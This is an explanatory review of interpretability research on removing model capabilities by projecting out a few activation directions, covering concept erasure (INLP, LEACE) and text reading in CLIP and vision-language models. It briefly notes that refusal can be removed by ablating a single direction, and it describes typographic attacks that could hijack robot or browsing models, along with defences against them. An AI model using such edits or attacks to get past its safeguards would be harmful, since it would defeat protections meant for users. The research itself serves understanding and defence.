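# How often whole capabilities of neural networks can be removed along a few linear directions

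## What does it mean for a capability to lie in a few directions?

A neural network represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. We can treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension per number, which means thousands of dimensions in current language models. Since 2024, researchers have found that some of the things a model does depend on a very small part of that space, sometimes a single dimension. When they remove that part, the model stops doing one thing but still does almost everything else. Known cases include refusing harmful requests, reading text in images, answering in a particular language and judging whether a syllogism is valid. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, are still investigating how common this is and what the model has actually lost when the behaviour disappears.

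### Activations, directions and rank

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector of d numbers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, this vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it (and, in its attention part, from the vectors of earlier tokens), and adds the result back in. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Layers exchange information by writing to the stream and reading from it through linear maps, and the stream itself does no processing.

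Information in the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The individual coordinates have no special meaning, because rotating the whole space, and the matrices that read from and write to it to match, would give a model with identical behaviour. The natural unit is therefore a direction, meaning a unit vector u pointing anywhere in the space. The component of an activation h along u is the dot product u·h, a single number that measures how much of that direction h contains.

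Several directions span a subspace, which is the set of all their combinations. The rank of the subspace is the number of independent directions in it. Two independent directions span a plane, which has rank 2, and adding a third direction in the same plane leaves the rank at 2. Some evidence suggests that models use such small subspaces. *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers communicate, found that earlier layers write features into low-rank subspaces that later layers read. One of these, in the older model GPT-2, is three-dimensional.

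*Logical subspace in LLMs* (Kean and Boix-Adsera, 2026) identifies a rank-2 subspace for logical inference in Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model whose activations have 4,096 entries. Two directions are about 0.05% of that space. Although a random subspace of that size holds almost nothing, a fitted one can hold a great deal. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) measured how translating a maths problem changes its activation in the related model Qwen2.5-7B, which has 3,584 dimensions. A random rank-100 subspace held 2.8% of the squared length of those changes, almost exactly 100/3,584, while a rank-100 subspace fitted to such changes held 74%.

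### Projecting out

To remove a subspace from an activation is to project it out, an operation that also goes by the name of ablation. Let U be a matrix whose r columns are unit vectors at right angles to one another, spanning the subspace. The edited activation is

h' = h − UUᵀh

The product Uᵀh gives the components of h along the r columns of U. Multiplying by U turns these components back into a full-length vector, which is then subtracted from h. For a single direction u, the formula becomes h' = h − (u·h)u.

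The toy activation h = (3, 1, 2) has a component of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 along the direction u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Subtracting 2.6u = (1.56, 2.08, 0) from h removes that component and leaves h' = (1.44, −1.08, 2). The component of h' along u is 0.6 × 1.44 − 0.8 × 1.08 = 0. All three entries of h' are still nonzero, but activations can no longer vary along u after this removal, so any two that differed only along u become identical.

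Setting a component to zero has a drawback. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a model. If the component along u normally hovers around 5, then zero is a value the later layers have never met, and they may misbehave for that reason alone. The usual remedy is to centre the operation on a mean activation m, taken over some body of reference text:

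h' = m + (I − UUᵀ)(h − m)

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. With m = (1, 0, 1) in the toy case, h' is (1.8, −0.6, 2), and its component along u is 0.6, the same as m's. Both versions destroy the same distinctions, since they differ only by a constant shift, but the centred one disturbs later computation less.

The opposite operation, retention, keeps the subspace and averages out everything else:

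h' = m + UUᵀ(h − m)

In the toy case this gives (2.2, 1.6, 1), whose component along u is 2.6, as in the original. In a real model with r = 2, retention keeps only two of the thousands of numbers that distinguish one activation from another.

An experimenter also has to choose where to apply the edit, because later layers can write a component back in after a projection removes it at one layer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a study of response modes in an 80-layer model, therefore projected one direction out at every layer. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) showed in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that an equivalent projection can be built into the weights, so that the model never writes along the direction.

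### The linear representation hypothesis and superposition

Researchers looked for directions because of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode meaningful properties of their input, called features, as directions in activation space. Its best-known early support came from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, split the hypothesis into two parts: activations break down into features that can be understood separately, and each feature has its own direction. They expect networks to encode features this way because networks consist mostly of linear maps, and a neuron can pick up a feature in one step if the feature lies along a direction, whereas other encodings would take more layers to unpack.

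Papers such as *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) commonly write this as h = b + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …, where b is a constant, each v is a nearly perpendicular unit vector and each α is the strength of one feature. We can measure a feature's strength by computing (h − b)·v, and change it by adding a multiple of v. Setting the strength to zero is the same as the centred projection above, with b in place of m. If the hypothesis held exactly, this would be enough to delete the feature.

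A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, and language surely involves more features than that. The proposed explanation, called superposition, is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly. The number of *almost* perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension. In one of the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, five features shared two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. Rarely active features seldom interfere with each other, so the network can tolerate some overlap.

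Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, bound the number of dimensions needed to store m features when at most k are active at once. If later layers must read the features linearly, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough, and not many fewer will do. Nonlinear reading would need only about k log(m/k). Either way, the number of features can be exponential in the number of dimensions. Real models do seem to store more features than they have dimensions. *Representational Capacity* (2026) cites work that extracted millions of interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, which has orders of magnitude fewer dimensions.

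Because of superposition, projecting out a direction u also removes part of other features. A feature whose direction has cosine c with u loses a share c² of its squared length. At c = 0.1 the loss is 1%, which a model can probably tolerate, but the losses add up as more directions are removed. Some features also need more than one direction. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives the examples of the days of the week and the months, which models arrange in a circle, and a circle takes two dimensions. To allow for such features, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) restated superposition in terms of many small subspaces packed into the same space.

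### Concepts, capabilities and dispositions

The linear representation hypothesis is about features, which are different from skills. It helps to distinguish three kinds of things an experimenter might remove.

A concept is a property of the input or the text, such as its language or whether a word is a noun. Researchers were removing concepts well before the recent cases. *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) found three- and four-dimensional subspaces in BERT, an early language model, that separated kinds of verbs and kinds of nouns, and projected them out to see how BERT's predictions changed. A capability is something the model can do, measured by a score on a task such as multiplying numbers or transcribing a street sign. A disposition is a tendency to do or not to do something the model can do. Refusal is the standard example. A model can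 stop refusing to explain how a poison works without any change in its knowledge of chemistry.

If the linear representation hypothesis is true, it is unsurprising that a concept can be projected out, and not very surprising that a disposition can be, if it amounts to a choice between two actions. But a capability such as multiplication involves reading the digits, forming partial products, carrying and writing out the answer, and the hypothesis doesn't imply that all of these steps depend on one or two directions. Claims about whole capabilities therefore need more evidence than claims about concepts.

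A capability *collapses* onto r directions when projecting out those directions brings its score near chance and leaves performance on other tasks largely intact. Chance is 50% for a question with two options and close to zero for an open-ended sum. Kean and Boix-Adsera counted any reply outside the permitted answer labels as wrong, which is reasonable, but a model that has only lost the answer format can then look like one that has lost the skill.

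### Readable, steerable, stored

A direction can be related to a skill in at least three ways, and papers often conflate them.

The weakest meaning is that the property can be read from the activations. A linear classifier, or probe, takes the activations as input and predicts, for example, whether an argument is valid. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information in linearly decodable form, but the model may not use it. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls information "epiphenomenal" if it is present in the activations but has no causal link to the output.

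A stronger claim is that the behaviour can be steered, meaning that adding a multiple of the direction while the model runs changes what the model does. Being able to read a behaviour from a direction does not guarantee that the direction can steer it. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that the model Llama-3.1-8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe could tell these failures from other failures with 71.6% accuracy, against 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind, which is a weak signal but far too consistent to be luck. Liu then tried 29 ways of steering with fixed directions on 1,273 questions, and accuracy did not change. The same set-up did steer refusal, so the tools were working. Liu also cites a starker case from Basu and colleagues (2026), in which a model's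 internal signal of a clinical hazard could be read almost perfectly, but four kinds of intervention failed to make use of it. Nadaf (2026) reports the reverse, behaviour that can be steered without being readable.

Part of the explanation is that the best direction for reading a feature can differ from the direction along which the model writes it. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two features, "cat" and "happy", whose directions overlap. Suppose the model writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). The probe that reads "cat" without interference is then (1, −1), since its dot product with "happy" is zero, and the probe for "happy" is (0, 1). Projecting out the writing direction (1, 0) removes the "cat" signal and leaves the "happy" reading unchanged. Projecting out the reading direction (1, −1) sets the "cat" reading to zero, but adds half the strength of "cat" to the "happy"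 reading. Judged by the "cat" probe alone, the removal would look successful, even though it had made the model partly confuse "cat" with "happy". Yao and colleagues point out more generally that probes and steering vectors are different mathematical objects, even though a computer stores both as d numbers. If one stretches an axis of the space, a steering vector stretches with it, while a probe has to shrink to give the same reading.

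The strongest claim is that the skill is stored in the directions. This is hard to make sense of literally, because the weights persist after the model has finished its answer but the activations do not. A direction can hold at most an intermediate result on its way from one set of weights to another. If a narrow set of directions carries a computed result onward without doing the computation, it is an output channel. Ablating it can block the result while leaving the computation intact, so ablation on its own cannot distinguish an output channel from the place where the computation happens. Jiang (2026) rightly argues in *Refit the Probe* that deleting a subspace can show that a model cannot solve a task without certain directions, but not that the computation happens in them.

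### What would count as evidence

Ablation tests whether a model needs a subspace for a skill. If the skill survives when the subspace is projected out, the model did not need it. Ablation often reduces a behaviour without eliminating it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* studied a behaviour it calls derailing. Projecting out the direction reduced the number of derailed completions from 21 of 50 to 9 in one half of the experiment, and from 23 of 50 to 5 in the other. So the direction accounted for most of the behaviour, and something else accounted for the rest.

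Sufficiency has two meanings in this literature. The first is that adding a direction produces the behaviour. The second is retention, meaning that the model still solves the task when the later layers receive only the subspace and an average of everything else. Retention is more informative about capabilities, but it shows only that the later layers can finish the task from the subspace. The earlier layers ran with the full space and may have needed it. Finding that a rank-2 subspace is sufficient is therefore less remarkable late in the network than near the input.

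The ablation also has to be selective, because damage to the target task is weak evidence if every other task suffers too. Kean and Boix-Adsera tested their ablation on word recall, general knowledge, multiplication and several other tasks, and compared the model's predictions for ordinary text before and after. The logic task labelled its answers 1 and 2, so they also ran the same knowledge questions with those labels and then with A and B. If the ablation hurt performance only with 1 and 2, that would suggest it had removed the model's means of outputting those labels.

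Directions fitted to one set of examples should also work on others. In thousands of dimensions, some direction nearly always fits the data at hand by chance. When Liu removed three fitted directions out of 4,096, the accuracy of a three-way classifier of failures fell from 51.4% to 25.8%, below the 33.3% expected from guessing, while removing random directions had no effect. But when Liu fitted the directions on one half of the data and tested them on the other, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. A harder test is whether directions also work on new kinds of example, such as arguments in unfamiliar wording or with made-up nouns.

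Removing a subspace should at least be compared with removing a random subspace of the same rank, since deleting enough directions of any kind does damage. Jiang trained small transformers, 128 dimensions wide, to track how deeply brackets are nested. Removing 32 directions chosen with the help of probes eliminated 83% of the model's above-chance accuracy, while removing 32 random ones eliminated 4%. With 100 directions the figures were 93% and 59%, which made the comparison much less informative.

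At low rank, however, random subspaces are a weak control because they contain so little of the variance in the activations. A fairer control is a subspace of equally high variance that has no particular connection to the task. Punglia and colleagues projected out ten language directions at one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, which cut the accuracy of an existing language classifier from 100% to 36%. Projecting out ten random directions had no effect, but projecting out the ten directions of greatest variance, found without any reference to language, also cut accuracy to 36%. The random control alone would have made the language directions look special.

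A direction can have high variance without being important, though. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) found middle layers in the Qwen3 models where the directions holding 98% of the variance carried almost no information about which of ten languages a word came from, while the remaining 2% was enough to identify the language with at least 99% accuracy. For steering, where the vector's length matters, the corresponding control is a random vector of the same length as the steering vector, as used by Srivastav (2026) in *Steering the Language Axis*.

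### Frozen and retrained probes

These tests don't show whether the information is still in the activations after the projection, so researchers return to probes. They can use a frozen probe, which is trained before the ablation and applied unchanged afterwards, or a retrained probe, which is trained from scratch on the ablated activations. If the frozen probe fails, the projection has disturbed the particular format that the probe had learned to read. Researchers can conclude that the property is no longer linearly decodable only if a retrained probe fails.

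Jiang shows the difference with a two-number example. Let y be a yes-or-no property, and suppose the network stores it twice, as h = (y, y). A probe trained on h might use only the first entry. Projecting out that entry changes the activation to (0, y), which makes the frozen probe useless, but a retrained probe can still read y from the second entry without any loss. The model's own performance collapses if its later layers read the first entry, even though the second still contains y, and is unchanged if they read the second.

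The same pattern appeared in the trained networks. The bracket-tracking transformer lost close to a third of its task accuracy when the probe's direction was projected out, yet a retrained probe was still right every time. Jiang concludes that removing a single direction does not test whether a model needs the information, whatever the result. This seems correct about the information, but the model did depend on the copy that was removed. That may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether the behaviour can be switched off.

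The retrained probe is usually linear, so it may miss a property that survives in nonlinear form. Jiang cites an attempt by Ravfogel and colleagues (2022) to erase a property so that one kind of nonlinear classifier could not find it, but another kind still could.

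## Why can one direction hide a yes-or-no property?

For any yes-or-no property, there is always a single direction whose removal stops linear probes, even retrained ones, from reading the property in the data used to fit that direction. This is a theorem about labelled points in space, so it applies to the rows of a spreadsheet as well as to the activations of a language model. If an experimenter projects one direction out of a model and no linear probe can read a binary property any more, that alone is little evidence about how the model represents the property. Researchers took about three years to work this out, and results from their first method seemed to suggest the opposite.

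### Removing one classifier after another

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) wanted to remove gender from word embeddings. Earlier work had projected out a direction chosen by hand, such as "he" minus "she", but they used a classifier to find the direction. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict the property, then projects the classifier's direction out of every vector. It repeats both steps on the resulting vectors until no classifier beats guessing the most common class. They repeated the steps because a second classifier could often still beat chance after the first projection.

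Ravfogel and colleagues tried the method on the 7,500 most male-biased and 7,500 most female-biased words in GloVe, a standard set of word vectors. A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly at first but was right 49.3% of the time after 35 rounds. They concluded that the gender subspace has dozens to hundreds of dimensions.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test which properties a model uses. They removed a grammatical property from BERT's activations and measured whether BERT got worse at predicting words. As one control, they removed the same number of random directions. As another, they supplied the true labels as extra input and retrained the output step, to see whether the missing labels accounted for the damage. Removing coarse parts of speech (no, verb and so on) cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing random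 directions cut it to 89.7%. Removing information about whether a word began a phrase did no harm, even though a probe could read it with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Across six properties, they detected no relation between how well a probe could read a property and how much BERT relied on it.

In retrospect, INLP removed an oddly large number of directions. It removed 36 to hide whether a word begins a phrase, which is a yes-or-no property, and 738 to hide which of 41 grammatical relations a word stands in, although BERT's vectors have only 768 entries. Removing 738 random directions lowered accuracy to 12.3%, so the 7.1% accuracy after the targeted removal is hard to interpret.

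### Equal means are enough

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that no linear predictor can beat the best constant guess if and only if the mean activation is the same in every class. To hide a property from linear predictors, a removal therefore has to make these means equal. The theorem compares predictors by a convex loss, a penalty whose graph never bends downward, such as squared error or the logistic loss used to train most probes.

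A linear predictor gives each activation a score w·h + b, so the average score in a class is the score of that class's mean. If all classes have the same mean, they also have the same average score. With a convex loss, replacing every score with that average never raises the expected loss, so no linear predictor can beat the best constant guess. If two class means differ, a linear predictor can beat that guess by adding a small weight along the difference between the means. This moves the scores the right way on average, and the loss falls if the weight is small enough.

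Making the class means coincide is enough to hide a property from linear probes. Two means differ along a single line, and in general the differences between k means span at most k − 1 dimensions. Projecting out that span makes the means equal. Hiding which of ten languages a text is in therefore takes at most nine directions, and hiding a yes-or-no property takes at most one, however many dimensions the network has and however it came to represent the property.

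Removing one direction can also hide meaningless labels. If a few hundred activations are labeled by coin toss, a linear probe in thousands of dimensions can normally learn the labels perfectly. Projecting out the difference between the two class means then leaves every retrained linear probe at chance on those same activations. For this reason, He, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a probe at chance on the data used to fit the removal is no evidence about new data. The projection also has to be complete. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) points out that if a filter shrinks some components without zeroing them, a new linear probe with larger weights can undo it.

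When two classes have the same mean, a linear classifier can't beat a constant prediction on a convex loss, but it can still beat one on accuracy, which is not convex. Suppose one class has nine points at 1 and one at −9, and the other has nine points at −1 and one at 9. Both means are zero, so logistic regression can do no better than a constant, but a threshold set by hand at zero classifies 90% of the points correctly. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) noted this sensitivity to outliers when it proposed projecting out the difference between the two class means. The problem seems to matter little in practice. On the GloVe gender words, this single projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, a level INLP took 14 rounds to reach.

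### A two-dimensional example

Suppose two classes have means (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 on each coordinate. Either coordinate alone predicts the class with 84% accuracy, and the two together reach 92%. Someone who looked at the coordinates separately might conclude that the property occupies two dimensions. Deleting the first coordinate would seem to confirm this, because the second still gives 84%.

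However, the means differ only along u = (1, 1)/√2, so projecting out u sends both of them to (0, 0). Each point keeps only its component along (1, −1)/√2, which is noise with the same distribution in both classes, so no probe of any kind can do better than 50%. Removing one direction has made both features uninformative, although each was informative on its own.

### Why LEACE projects at a slant

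Projecting out the difference of the means hides a binary property, but it may remove more than it has to. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear edit (with a constant shift) that makes the means coincide while changing the activations as little as possible on average:

h' = h − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ)

Here μ is the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. (If Σ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place.) Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) whitens the activations, meaning that it rescales them to have variance 1 in every direction. P is an ordinary projection onto the span of the whitened mean differences, and Σ^(1/2) undoes the whitening. For two classes whose means differ by δ, the formula reduces to

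h' = h − c(h) δ, with c(h) = δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

An ordinary projection uses one direction to determine both what to subtract and how much. LEACE subtracts along δ but measures the amount along Σ⁻¹δ, which usually points in a different direction. This is called an oblique projection. The two directions resemble the writing and reading directions in Garg and colleagues' "cat" and "happy" example.

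A small example shows the benefit of LEACE over ordinary projection. Let y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let n be independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and let h = (y + n, n). The second coordinate carries no information about y on its own, but it equals the noise in the first. The means differ along (1, 0), and an ordinary projection that removes this direction gives (0, n). LEACE gives (n, n), removing y from the first coordinate but leaving the noise. Both edits hide y completely, but the mean squared change is 2 for the ordinary projection and 1 for LEACE. In a real model, the "noise" would include everything else the activation encodes.

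The same case explains why INLP can need so many rounds. The best classifier subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which recovers y exactly, so its direction is (1, −1)/√2. Projecting that out leaves both coordinates equal to n + y/2. The class means still differ, and if the noise is Gaussian, a second classifier is right about 69% of the time. INLP therefore runs a second round, which removes the only dimension left and all the information in it. Haghighatkhah and colleagues attribute the problem to INLP's use of support vector machines, whose direction depends mostly on the points nearest the boundary. A high number of rounds shows that the classifiers' directions don't match the difference between the class means, not that the network spread the property over that many dimensions.

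Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran three of the BERT experiments with both methods. BERT's word-prediction accuracy was 94.1% before any removal. The figures in brackets are for removing the same number of random directions.

| Property | Classes | INLP projections | Accuracy after INLP | LEACE directions | Accuracy after LEACE |
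|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 41 | 779 | 8.7% (4.7%) | 41 | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Fine part of speech | 45 | 765 | 14.6% (4.9%) | 45 | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Coarse part of speech | 12 | 240 | 73.0% (90.2%) | 12 | 90.2% (94.0%) |

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues count one direction per class, one more than the theorem requires. For the first two properties, random removal did more damage than INLP, as expected when 765 or more random directions take up practically all of a 768-dimensional space. With LEACE, targeted removal always did more damage than random removal. Linear information about grammatical relations adds about 7 points to BERT's accuracy, not the 85 estimated with INLP. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues restored the true relations, accuracy recovered to 96.6% after LEACE but only to 87.1% after INLP, so INLP had probably destroyed much other information too.

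### What equal means leave behind

In the two-dimensional example, no information about the class survived because the noise was the same in both classes. If the noise instead has a standard deviation of 1 in the first class and 3 in the second, projecting out (1, 1)/√2 still makes the means coincide, and a linear probe trained in the usual way still returns a constant. But the remaining component t tends to be larger in magnitude in the second class, so guessing the second class whenever |t| exceeds about 1.57 gives 74% accuracy. A probe that can compute t², or a small neural network, can apply this rule.

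Something like this happened with the GloVe words, where a network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after all 35 rounds of INLP and with 81.6% accuracy after the single mean projection. Blocking nonlinear probes in general requires matching the whole distributions of the classes. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, train a projection to do this as nearly as possible. However, the number of directions to remove is then no longer fixed at k − 1. It becomes a setting that trades erasure against preserving other information, and they find no value that is best everywhere.

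A property can also remain linearly readable within subgroups after it has been removed overall, because equal means overall don't imply equal means within each subgroup. A study by He and colleagues used chest X-rays in which the presence of a chest tube is strongly associated with a collapsed lung. After LEACE had removed tube status from the image embeddings, it was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. They prove that when two binary labels are associated, removing one overall must either erase the linear signal for the other or leave the first linearly readable within groups defined by the other.

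### A property that does seem one-dimensional

Even a nonlinear probe seems to recover little of some properties after linear removal. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) studied how three models with one to three billion parameters choose between "a" and "an", which are allomorphs, or variant forms of the same unit of language. The choice depends on the next word's sound, not its spelling, as in "an hour" and "a university". Kim and Lee trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of about 9,000 tokens per model for which spelling and sound agree, then tested it on exceptions such as "hour". It classified 41 of 41, 39 of 41 and 49 of 50 exceptions correctly in the three models.

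They then projected out the classifier's direction, as in the first round of INLP, and trained new probes. Linear probes fell to between 38% and 52% in cross-validation, below the 57–61% obtained with shuffled labels. The theorem did not guarantee this drop, because it concerns the direction between the class means, and they had removed a classifier's direction. The scores below chance suggest that the two directions were nearly the same. If the class means are equal over the full set, any difference between them in the training portion is reversed in the test portion, so a probe that learns this difference tends to predict the wrong class.

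The result for a small neural network is more informative. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) on the exceptions fell from at least 0.98 to between 0.49 and 0.54. The theorem doesn't predict this drop, so it is some evidence that the vowel-or-consonant property lies along one direction in these embeddings. The evidence is weak because each model had only 41 to 50 exceptions. About 70% of them started with a consonant sound, so each test included roughly a dozen words that start with a vowel sound, like "hour". The network had also learned from words whose spelling and sound agree. If it had picked up leftover traces of both, they would have favored opposite answers on the exceptions and could have cancelled out.

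The models also use the direction to choose between "a" and "an". Kim and Lee created 500 artificial token embeddings and varied only their component along this direction. As that component moved from the average for consonants to the average for vowels, the models switched from "a" to "an" for most of the embeddings.

### Labels and capabilities

The theorem is about a label attached to activations at one point in a network, and later layers are not limited to linear operations. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports an experiment that used LEACE to erase a measure of how spatially extended an object is from the output of an early block. This measure is a number rather than a class, but hiding it from linear predictors also requires removing only one direction. The share of its variance that a retrained linear probe could explain fell from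 90% to zero. After the next attention step, it was back at 91%, almost the same as without the erasure. The network had rebuilt a linear copy from information that the projection had not removed.

A capability differs even more from a yes-or-no label, because it is a computation with many possible inputs and outputs. For example, the product of two three-digit numbers has up to six digits. Each digit has ten possible values, so removing nine directions is enough to hide one digit from linear probes, and removing 54 is enough to hide all six. This would hide the answer at one point in the model, but we still wouldn't know how many directions the model needs to compute it.

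For tasks with a yes-or-no outcome, such as judging a syllogism or deciding whether to refuse, the theorem guarantees that removing one direction is enough to hide the outcome from linear probes. It takes experiments to find out whether the model also becomes unable to do the task.

A direction that a model has been shown to use may serve only one of the skills that depend on the property. Kim and Lee gave the models the same made-up words and asked directly whether each began with a vowel sound. Varying the direction that had switched the article from "a" to "an" affected the answers only weakly and inconsistently.

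## Can the ability to read text in images be projected away?

A model that reads text in an image has to produce the right string out of an enormous number of possible ones, so the theorem about yes-or-no labels gives no reason to expect that removing a direction or two would remove this ability. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) nevertheless reports that the ability nearly disappeared in Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) with 4 billion parameters. Projecting three directions out of each of five neighbouring layers lowered its reading accuracy by 76.3 percentage points and raised its accuracy at counting objects by 6.9. The same method gave less clear-cut results in four other models, and the directions may represent something other than reading.

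### Typographic attacks on CLIP

Removing a model's ability to read could protect it from typographic attacks, in which someone adds misleading words to an image or a physical object and the model responds to the words instead of the object. Researchers first described the problem in CLIP, a pair of networks that learn to give an image and its caption similar vectors. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the photograph's vector with the vectors of captions such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest. In 2021, Goh and colleagues found that sticking a piece of paper with "iPad" written on it to an apple shifted CLIP's prediction towards "iPad". According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), such attacks reduced accuracy by 26% on average in a later benchmark of 99 vision-language models.

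Some of these errors could be dangerous. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) added misleading labels to photographs of skin lesions, and a CLIP model's accuracy at detecting melanoma fell from 84.1% to 62.1% on one dataset. Steinberg and Gal worry that an attacker could hijack models that control robots or browse the web by placing text in an image.

In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) tried to separate written from visual concepts by training a matrix to project CLIP's 512-dimensional vectors into a smaller space. A penalty kept the matrix's directions nearly perpendicular. One version was trained to match pictures of words, including nonsense words, with the same words as text. It worked best with 64 dimensions, an eighth of the original number, and retained most of CLIP's ability to read. Given photographs of words,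 it picked the right word out of 1,000 in 64.6% of cases, compared with 69.4% for the full vectors.

Another version of the projection learned to ignore writing. It worked best when it kept 256 of the space's 512 dimensions. Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 77.2% on 180 photographs of objects with misleading labels, but fell from 56.7% to 50.4% on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a standard test set. Pictures generated with the help of this projection still contained some letters.

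*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) edits smaller units, the features of a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Joseph and colleagues trained one with 49,152 features on CLIP's last layer and switched off 495 of them. These features were more active when an image contained added text, or pointed in similar directions to features that were. Accuracy on Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs rose from 54% to 79%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by 0.7 points. The 495 features are only 1% of the dictionary, but their directions could span almost two-thirds of the layer's 768 dimensions, so the result is not evidence that reading has low rank. The edit did little damage because it subtracted each feature only where that feature was active.

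Hufe and colleagues removed attention heads instead. A head is a part of an attention layer that picks out certain tokens and copies information from them to others. CLIP collects its information about the whole image in one token, so they ranked the heads by how much of this token's attention went to text. They cut off the heads' contributions to this token one at a time, for as long as accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than a point. Removing 8 to 29 heads, at most about 10% of the total, raised accuracy on attacked images by 17 to 22 points.

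These models could still read, although the largest one's accuracy at picking the right word from a short list fell from 74.8% to 54.5%. *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026) rightly distinguishes the ability to read text from the text's influence on the answer, and a defence only has to stop the influence. But detecting the text and blurring it protected all five models better than removing heads did, by up to 11 points, so some of the influence remained too. *QuISE* (2026) also edits the image, replacing misleading words with ones unrelated to the question, so it needs no access to the model's internals.

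Internal defences have since improved. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports that steering the pathways that carry text cut the success rate of attacks with large lettering from 39.1% to 2.8%. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) find the relevant attention heads without labelled images and shift their attention away from the image patches. This improved accuracy under attack by up to 46.9% and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by at most about 1%.

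### Three directions per layer

A vision-language model turns the patches of an image into vectors and feeds them to a language model as additional tokens. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that removing information about text from CLIP's summary token leaves it in the patch tokens, which vision-language models also use. Steinberg and Gal therefore looked for the ability to read text in the language model's residual stream.

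They started with photographs of everyday scenes containing signs, labels and screens, from a dataset called EgoTextVQA. For each photograph they made a copy in which an inpainting model had filled the text regions with plausible background. They ran both versions through the model and subtracted the activations at each layer:

Δh = h(original) − h(inpainted)

They did this for 315 photographs and applied principal component analysis to the differences. This finds the direction that accounts for the most variation, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. At layer 17 of Qwen3-VL-4B, the first component explained 72.9% of the variance, so adding text seems to change the activations in much the same way across images. The figure describes only these differences and doesn't measure how much of the model's reading ability lies along the first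 component.

Steinberg and Gal then projected the top few components out of every token, both while the model processed the image and question and while it wrote its answer. They tested the edited model on photographs they had not used to find the components. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the expected string or was part of it.

The edit that cut reading by 76.3 points removed three components at each of layers 16 to 20. Steinberg and Gal fitted the components separately for each layer, so the edit used 15 directions in all, though those of neighbouring layers may be similar. The edit was very selective, judging by three other measures. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 98.3% on counting, and fell from 81.5% to 80.5% on spatial questions and from 75% to 73% on general questions about photographs.

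The components might have picked up traces of the inpainting instead of the text. To check, Steinberg and Gal tried three ways of covering the text, and removing the resulting directions lowered reading by 64 to 70 points with each. They also inpainted random boxes without text, matched to the text regions in number, size and shape. The first component of the differences this produced explained only 12.3% of the variance, and removing the resulting directions changed reading by 0.1 points.

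This rules out a general response to altered images, but removing unrelated directions of equally high variance might do similar damage. Setting the components to zero instead of to their average may also have contributed to the damage.

Removing more did not always do more damage. Removing one component across layers 16 to 20 lowered reading performance by 86.1 points, a larger drop than from removing three components across the same layers. Removing five components at layer 18 alone lowered it by 72.7 points, but removing five at each of layers 17, 18 and 19 lowered it by only 56.2. The damage probably depends in part on how later layers respond to the edited activations, because if the components simply held the information needed for reading, removing more should do at least as much harm.

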